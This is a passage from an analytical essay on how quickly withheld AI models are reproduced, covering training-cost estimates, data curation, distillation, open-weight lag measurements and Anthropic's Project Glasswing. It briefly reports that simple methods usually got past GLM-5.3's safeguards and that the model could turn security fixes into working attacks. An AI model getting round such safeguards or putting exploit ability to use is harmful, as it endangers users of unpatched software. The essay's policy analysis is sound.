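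MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that skill of this kind is crucial to building a bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs. MacKenzie reports that building a copy still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had spent on the original. Britain took five years, although more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so missing skill explains only part of the time they took.

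Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment that suggests the opposite. A weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design and gave them only unclassified information. They produced a design on paper, but did none of the casting, machining and testing that had slowed the Soviet and British programmes.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. The same is true of many AI rebuilds. Leahy's first GPT-2 was poor, and Meta restarted OPT-175B's training dozens of times, but outsiders still matched the original models in the end.

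### Code, data and skill turned into software

Tacit knowledge can become a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Deep learning frameworks similarly packaged the skills of deriving gradients and writing fast chip code.

Code also transfers skill more reliably than a blueprint does. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. A copied program performs almost exactly the same calculations on another computer, even if its new owner doesn't understand every line. The best evidence that withholding code protects something, at least from beginners, is that the Brown University students succeeded with Grover's code after Leahy had failed with a program he wrote himself.

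The best counterexample is OPT-175B, because Meta had the engineers to write its own code with little delay. Cottier was 90% confident that training code published long after a model speeds up the leading developers' next releases by at most a month, because those developers already have private versions.

Withholding data can protect more than withholding code, as in the worked example. But the protection ends once someone publishes a substitute, as the Brown students did for OpenAI's WebText. EleutherAI built The Pile without funding, and Cottier thought the dataset might have saved Meta more than a week.

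Frameworks contain little of the skill needed for very large training runs. Meta wrote some of it down in its logbook for OPT-175B. But a researcher who had trained large models told Cottier that companies need to design their training around their own hardware, which differs between them, so one group's fixes may not suit another's machines. Experts can also struggle to write down what they know. An American bomb designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that he had tried to write a secret textbook on bomb design and failed because it was "too dynamic".

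Coding agents can replace some of this experience with trial and error. That works well when a test takes minutes, as when an agent found faster settings for nanochat on a small model. Agents are weaker when they have to judge whether a result is right. Trial and error is harder still for a run on thousands of chips, because each mistake can waste days of expensive computing.

Tools may not be enough to reproduce a technology. Before 1991, Iraq bought advanced equipment and relevant software for its nuclear programme, but according to MacKenzie a shortage of skilled people held it back. Four of the 12 links through which Collins traced the laser's spread involved people moving to another laboratory for a long period. In AI, too, the quickest way to get the skill that tools don't supply may be to hire someone who has it.

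### What developers disclose

The argument that withholding is futile assumes that developers publish their methods. That was largely true of the nine language models from 2020 to 2022 that Cottier studied, whose developers almost always disclosed the architecture and hyperparameters. But five of the nine had no public training code, and only GPT-NeoX-20B had a fully public dataset.

Cottier thinks that companies disclosed their methods mainly to attract researchers, who want others to be able to check and admire their work. Business interests also influenced what they released. Nvidia, for example, published the code for its Megatron model, which encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, but not the weights, which might have made that training unnecessary. Companies also feared misuse, and a former Google engineer told Cottier that this was Google's most important reason for withholding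 language models.

Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would be more secretive in each later year than they were in 2022. Much of the later evidence fits that forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers, including comparisons that make its Gemini models look bad.

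Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. According to a summary from Fudan University, 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 came without training code, and only four were fully open source.

Another Stanford project scores large developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing and how people use their models. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that seven companies' individual scores also fell, with OpenAI down 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Meta and Mistral are known for open-weight models, so a company can release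 weights while becoming less open about how it made them.

Many younger companies never made a habit of publishing. A Chinese report by Xu (许) describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford University examined 317 AI start-ups that had reached a value of over $1 billion. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study did not count blog posts or companies' own technical reports, so it understates how much they disclose. One explanation, from Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, is that drug companies can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure.

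Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside evaluators of their models publish because they were worried about trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Some developers have responded to this secrecy by publishing more. EleutherAI, Meta and the group behind BLOOM all presented their models as giving researchers access that the leading companies had denied them. Cottier expected such releases to continue for at least five years, as long as one developer willing to publish could stay within about a year of the leaders. DeepSeek stayed within that range with R1 in January 2025.

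## Compute and curated data as the remaining barrier

A coding agent can now draft an implementation of a published method for a few dollars, but someone still has to train the model. For a large language model, that takes thousands of chips and trillions of tokens of carefully chosen text.

### The cost of one training run

The standard estimate of the computing needed to train a transformer is:

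training calculations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass does about four more calculations per weight, two to compute the weight's gradient and two to pass the gradient back to the earlier layer. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²³ calculations, which agrees with Cottier's figure. For a mixture of experts, the formula counts only the active weights, which are the ones each token uses.

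Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert calculations into dollars like this:

chip-hours = calculations / (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly price

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Denain and Wu, who write for the research group Epoch AI, assume that most training reaches 15% to 35% utilisation and that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00.

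The table applies these formulas to two open-weight models from 2026. The smaller is the 7-billion-weight model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The larger is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The main estimate assumes a chip like Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, running at 25% utilisation and costing $2 an hour.

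| | K2-Horizon 7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights | 6.9 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 21.9 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Calculations | 9.1 × 10²³ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 1.0 million | 10.9 million |
| Cost | $2.1 million | $22 million |
| Cost range under Denain and Wu's assumptions | $1.1–5.1 million | $12–55 million |

These are estimates, not the developers' own figures. They leave out later training stages, which for the K2 model include another 1.9 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek trained with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster, its cost would be about a third lower.

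The DeepSeek run would take about 45 days on 10,000 chips and more than 12 years on 100, so a small group could not make up for a lack of chips by training for longer.

### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run is a small part of developers' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Total spending on research compute was therefore about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. At those multiples, the $22 million cost of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final run would imply a total of roughly $100 million to $230 million.

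That is probably too high for a group copying one model, because a company's research budget also covers basic research and other products. A follower should also be able to skip experiments whose results the leader has revealed. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, so the three companies provide little evidence that followers need fewer experiments.

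Failures during training increase the compute needed. K2's largest model, with 375 billion weights, needed 40 rollbacks to saved copies of the weights older than the latest one. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the main training. A program checked the loss every half hour and restarted the run when the loss rose too far. Meta's engineers had largely done this by hand for OPT-175B. But at one point K2's training resumed from the same copy more than 40 times, and it got past the problem only after a rollback to an earlier copy.

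DeepSeek also found that rollbacks were not enough for V4, because the loss spikes came back. It published two techniques that kept training stable, but said it did not fully understand why they worked.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Costs have risen more slowly because each dollar spent on AI chips buys more performance, about 49% more every year since 2023.

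The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI. That is around 50 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and would cost about $1.1 billion at the same rental price. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Poleg's estimate is lower partly because it spreads the hardware's cost over its working life instead of assuming that the developer rents it.

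Meanwhile, better methods and data reduce the computing needed to reach any fixed level of performance. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing needed halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) arrives at about sixfold a year by combining many tests into one scale.
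- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level with the least computing so far.

MIRI's figure may be too high because a later model can benefit from what leading developers have published, and even from their models' outputs. All the estimates have weaknesses, because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used and a model can score well on a test without being equally good at real work.

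Algorithmic improvements may also help small projects less than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains to replacing an older architecture with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the conclusions about models trained with 10²³ are extrapolated.

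### Who can afford to catch up

Leading companies use efficiency gains to build better models rather than to cut their budgets. Training a model as capable as last year's best can therefore become cheaper even as the cost of training the most capable new models rises.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. If better methods cut the computing needed threefold a year and chips improve by 49%, the cost of matching that model falls about 4.5-fold a year. The time until a given budget is enough is:

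wait = log(cost today / budget) / log(yearly fall in cost)

The last column uses Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold fall in computing, which makes the cost fall about 15-fold a year.

| Budget for the final run | Wait at 4.5-fold a year | Wait at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | None |
| $10 million | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| $1 million | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| $100,000 | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |

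A rich company or a state has to wait only for its engineers to do the work, but a university department may have to wait years, by which time the leaders will have trained newer models. In the slower case, if frontier costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the leader's newest run would cost about $4.7 billion by the time the group with $1 million caught up with the earlier one.

Compute and curated data eventually stop being barriers, which is a problem for governments that want to limit dangerous models by controlling computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on training, and that dangerous models could eventually be trained on clusters too small to monitor. A fixed limit also covers more models as training budgets grow. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training by the start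 of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. The first, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

### Turning web pages into training text

Better data may explain much of the fall in computing needs. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two architectures are not that different. One explanation is that developers replaced messy web text with heavily processed and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about.

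Newer models also train on much more data. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, while K2's 7-billion-weight model trained on about 3,000. Extra training improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active weight in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

Companies rarely explain how they prepare their training text. The best public account is *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), which describes how a team at Hugging Face built a 15-trillion-token dataset. To test each step, the team trained small models that were identical except for their data and compared their average scores on a set of standard tests.

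| Step | What they did | Tokens left | Effect on the test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Took 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl and extracted the main text from the original pages | Not reported | Clearly better than using Common Crawl's own text files, which contain more menus and other clutter |
| Basic filtering | Removed adult sites, text not in English and repetitive pages | 36 trillion | Clear improvement |
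| Removal of duplicates | Removed near-copies within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Matched RefinedWeb, a strong public dataset |
| Older rules | Applied most of the filters from C4, a Google dataset | Not reported | Further improvement |
| New rules | Removed pages with many short lines, repeated lines or lines without closing punctuation | 15 trillion | Average score up about 1% |

To find duplicates, the program splits each document into overlapping sequences of five words. It computes 112 short fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if all eight fingerprints in any group match. If the documents share a fraction s of their sequences, the probability of a match is:

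1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 77% for documents that are 75% similar and 98.8% for those that are 85% similar.

Penedo and colleagues first tried the obvious approach of removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, but this left only 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Someone rebuilding the dataset who read only that the developers "removed duplicates" could easily make the same mistake.

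Another filter produced a larger gain on knowledge tests. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings, and applied the classifier to all of FineWeb. The 1.3 trillion tokens that passed became FineWeb-Edu. Training models on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised their scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam on which guessing earns 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

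FineWeb's developers trained over 70 test models, which took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, or $160,000 at $2 an hour. Anyone who downloads FineWeb benefits from those tests for free. But the test models had only 1.7 billion weights, so the best choices for a much larger model could be different. K2's developers did not want to rely on small tests alone, so they chose their data mix by predicting scores at full scale.

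Mixing is the last step, in which developers decide how much of each source to use. FineWeb contains only web pages and probably little code, so most developers would need to add other sources. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 57 datasets whose shares changed during training. K2's developers also increased the share of web text partway through training their largest model.

### The data recipe and what money has to buy

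Developers who release a model's weights seldom release this knowledge. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. DeepSeek's report on V4, for example, lists broad categories of data such as web pages, code and long documents, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the report names no specific datasets or licence sources.

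Some releases are more complete. Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model's weights, data and training code. In November 2026, three months after Mozilla's analysis, K2's developers released 21.6 terabytes of training data and the programs that produced it, including those that made the data for later training stages.

Three kinds of data are harder to get than web pages:

- **Licensed text.** A publisher's archive may be available only under contract, and a rebuilder may not know which archives the original developer used. Even if it does, it has to negotiate its own deal or find a substitute.
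- **Human feedback.** Developers pay people to write good answers or to choose the better of two. A rival can see how the finished model behaves, but not the judgements that shaped it. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies such data, had a revenue of over $1 billion.
- **Training environments for agents.** An environment gives the model a task and somewhere to do it, such as a simulated computer, a search engine or a simulated customer. A program then checks the result and provides the reward. Somebody has to build each environment and make sure that the model cannot earn the reward without doing the task.

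OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and training environments, according to Epoch AI. A well-funded rival can buy similar ones, often from the same suppliers, so this barrier, too, mainly keeps out groups with less money.

### Distillation

Distillation can avoid much of this expense by training a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Those outputs already reflect the data and computing that went into the teacher, so the student's developer needs less of both.

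DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT from 2019, was an early example of using a large model to train a small one. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% does not include the compute Google had already used to train BERT. Microsoft's later Phi models showed that small models could also learn a great deal from synthetic text.

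Laboratories now distill their own models. K2's smallest model was trained partly by distillation from several teacher models, and The Decoder describes in-house distillation as central to the later training of DeepSeek-V4. So signs of distillation in a model are not evidence that its developer copied a competitor.

The leading American companies complain about distillation without permission, as OpenAI did in a 2026 memo about DeepSeek. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than it attributed to DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Denain and Wu consider this consistent with MiniMax's relatively low spending on experiments. They also mention a report that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but give it little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

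How much distillation explains is disputed. If each of the 13 million exchanges contained 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the total would be roughly 13 billion to 130 billion. That is at most 0.4% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, too little to replace the general training that produces a base model. But K2's largest model used 330 billion tokens in its final round of fine-tuning on examples. Millions of good answers from a stronger model could replace a useful part of that stage, which is also where human feedback and training environments cost the most.

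Distillation may not explain all of the fall in computing needs. Epoch AI also notes that some estimates still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data. A follower with a good base model probably saves time and money by distilling a leader's model, but a group without a good base model still has to pay for one or download somebody else's.

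### Are data and computing becoming commodities?

Compute and data will not remain much of a barrier if anyone can buy chip time and download good data. This objection is strongest for data. FineWeb is free, and *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another dataset whose developers built on FineWeb instead of repeating the work. K2's release includes much of the roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text its developers generated for training. Even tools for training agents are becoming public. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot released three pieces of its training infrastructure, including AgentEnv, along with Kimi K3's weights.

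K2 is a good test because its developers published nearly everything. By the same formula and assumptions as before, repeating the main training of its largest model, which took 2.4 million chip-hours, would cost about $5 million. The free data would save a rebuilder a great deal of work, but not the expense of computing time. The resulting model would still trail other strong open-weight models on the hardest science questions.

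Small amounts of chip time are easy to rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A capable group outside those companies could therefore find enough chips for a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

Renting enough compute for a frontier training run is much harder. The run needs tens of thousands of chips or more, connected by fast links and available for months, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. The leading companies can also outbid almost everyone. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Building a one-gigawatt data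 centre instead takes about $38 billion up front and roughly two years.

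## How long a delay lasts now and what it is worth

The need for chips and curated data limits the newest models to a few companies, but only temporarily. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly three to ten months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The figure depends on the test and on what counts as catching up.

### Current estimates of the lag

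| Date of the estimate | What it compares | Lag of the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Mid-2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Mid-2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity, British government tests | 4 to 7 months |
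| October 2026 | Cybersecurity, several tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

The three-month figure comes from Epoch AI, which combines scores from many tests into one index of general ability. For its update in May 2026, Epoch AI calculated the lag like this:

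1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that one.
3. Count the days since then, and average the counts over the whole period.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treats the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The scores are uncertain enough that Kimi could still count as level with Gemini. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

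Public tests may overstate the ability of open-weight models, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A 2026 comparison of 17 tests therefore separated public tests from those whose owners keep the questions private. It measured the lag between the first closed model to pass a given score and the first open-weight model to pass the same score. The lag was about twice as long on the private tests. Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested, because people running private tests often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, and the hosted copies sometimes work slightly worse. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

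The December figures are from Raschka, who used the same method that gave a lag of 130 days for R1. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag grew to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On a simulated multi-step attack, it got about as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, but AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models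 from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

In October, Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this is not good evidence that the gap widened again over the summer.

### Unreleased models and other causes of the lag

These estimates are based on models that outsiders could test or use, and leading companies do not always release their best ones, as with DeepMind's Gopher. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company was ahead for seven. Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that the true lag may be longer than their figures because of private models.

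Withholding methods and code is only one cause of the lag. A developer with fewer chips would still trail even if the leaders published everything. Cottier estimates that missing code explains very little of the time Meta took to match GPT-3. Distillation, by contrast, helps followers catch up.

The lag also depends on companies choosing to release their models' weights. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. If Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all did the same with their best models, the measured lag would grow by months, although nobody would have become less able to build such models. The figures therefore measure how long the public waits for downloadable weights under present conditions, not how much time a company gains by keeping a particular method secret.

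### The dispute over delay

Sceptics argue that withholding a model fails to stop its intended targets, such as governments and rich criminal groups that can pay to train their own, but does stop everyone else, including graduate students who want to study its weaknesses. In his 2019 article on GPT-2, Hugh Zhang added that exposure helps protect people, since faked photographs do limited harm when everybody knows about Photoshop. On this view, delaying a model's release also delays people learning to be suspicious.

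Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes a newer version of the argument. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for attacks that use AI. Uren reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now restrict these abilities to people with good intentions, and agrees. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, "significantly less capable" at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. A much stronger open-weight model arrived about two months after Uren's article. Uren was right about the direction, but a two-month delay is still useful to people who have software to repair.

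Whittlestone and Ovadya, and Shevlane and Dafoe, accept that a capable actor will eventually reproduce a withheld model. They still argue for restraint because many other people who might misuse the model have little money, skill or patience, and each extra step needed to get a working copy makes some of them give up. Withholding can therefore reduce harm without stopping everyone.

Sceptics reasonably reply that one capable group can remove the obstacle for all the others by publishing its copy. The Brown University students did this with GPT-2, and Meta did it in part with OPT-175B. The obstacle lasts only until somebody releases comparable weights, so its value depends on how long that takes.

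The value of a delay also depends on who does the harm. Spam, fraud and harassment involve many people with modest skills, and a few months without an easy tool could prevent a good deal of it. The delay before a public version appears hardly matters for sabotage by a foreign intelligence service, which can build or steal a model in secret.

The sceptics' complaint that a delay holds back honest researchers is harder to answer. A developer can give selected people early access, as OpenAI did during GPT-2's staged release, but it then decides who counts as honest and what they may study. The researchers it leaves out still have to wait the full length of the delay.

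### Software flaws and flaws in people

Much of the debate about publishing AI research borrows from computer security, where specialists have long argued about when to reveal a flaw in a program. The usual compromise is for the finder to tell the program's maker privately, then publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that is sooner. Publication puts pressure on slow companies and lets other people protect themselves.

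Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this practice suits software better than it suits AI. They compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The benefit to attackers depends mainly on whether they would have found the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders depends on how many more people will look for a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

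Defenders can often fix a flaw in a web browser easily, because the browser has an owner, the patch may be a few lines of code, and an automatic update can carry it to most users. A program that writes convincing lies exploits people's trust in what they read, which no software update can fix. Remedies such as teaching people to be wary or changing how banks check identities are slow, expensive and incomplete. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers against assuming that openness favours defence just because it often does in software.

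How much a delay helps defenders depends on what the AI model can do. If it is good at finding flaws in software, defenders with early access can repair flaws before attackers use them. They can do less in the same few months about a model that is good at deceiving people. The delay still postpones some harm, but the danger may be nearly as great when it ends. GPT-2's staged release, for instance, ended without a dependable detector for the model's text.

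A cautious developer would most like to withhold abilities with no remedy for good, but a developer acting alone can withhold them only until others catch up.

### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried delaying a release under the conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison suggests are most favourable to delay. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how attackers could exploit them. Anthropic did not put the model on sale. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix the flaws first.

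| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights for two weeks |
| Late August | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 |
| 29 September | Anthropic says that models with similar abilities have arrived |

Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June group came from more than 15 countries and added industries such as power, water and healthcare. The first partners had the model for a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public, and the June group had it for less than three months.

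**Partners' own software.** Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that, after a month and a half, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed, and outsiders cannot work out the number because companies often repair their own products quietly.

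**Open-source software.** Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 free programs that much of the internet relies on, and it publishes the results. The figures for 2 November, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), shrink at every stage:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
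| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Marked as reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck considers this a poor return. In its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity points out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws between early September and early November but recorded only 15 more fixes. Over the same period, the number of duplicates (flaws that someone else had also found) rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers were known to have used only two.

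Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 possible flaws would be misleading, because people had checked only a sixth of those flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the public list leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. The list also seems to be out of date. Garrity's count of catalogued flaws is twice the number Anthropic had marked as fixed, and at the end of November EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed fixes. The low number of known attacks could mean that the flaws were of little use to criminals, or that defenders repaired them in time.

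Even with the higher figure, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws, months after the head start had ended. Garrity's central point, that flaws are now found far faster than they are fixed, therefore holds for open-source software. Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to send reports more slowly. A project that could handle only one such flaw at a time would fix about ten in five months, however many the model found.

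Businesses fixed flaws in their own code faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks. That model was already generally available, so defenders could have done part of this work without special access. Mozilla's results suggest that the withheld model gave some further benefit, at least to an organisation with enough engineers to act on what it found.

### When others caught up

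Early in June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai released one, GLM-5.3, in less than three. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that such models "have now arrived" and found that simple methods usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

It is less certain how nearly equal the two models are. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports a comparison in which Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50 out of 410. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is harder to interpret. Counting back from its publication in October gives March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights gives January or February, which would make GLM-5.3 somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview.

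Another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came much sooner, on 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began. AISI names GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as two of the largest jumps in cybersecurity ability it has seen. Anthropic's restraint did not hold back a rival laboratory. But OpenAI could still monitor GPT-5.5's users and ban them, which no developer can do once people have downloaded the weights.

By early October, no sign of the feared surge in attacks was apparent. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attack publicly linked to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert considers this a reason not to ban open-weight models, but the evidence is modest. Investigators often cannot tell which tools an attacker used, and a month is a short time to plan, carry out and discover a serious attack.

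Z.ai also delayed releasing its model's weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company first gave selected security partners controlled access while it tested the model's safeguards. It then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A serious flaw from Mythos Preview took about two weeks to fix on average.

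As such models spread, flaws also stay secret for less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. The company's reasons are that AI can now help to write fixes and that a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found with another. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers are more likely to get the knowledge anyway, so keeping it private protects less. But a fix helps only people who install it, and Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

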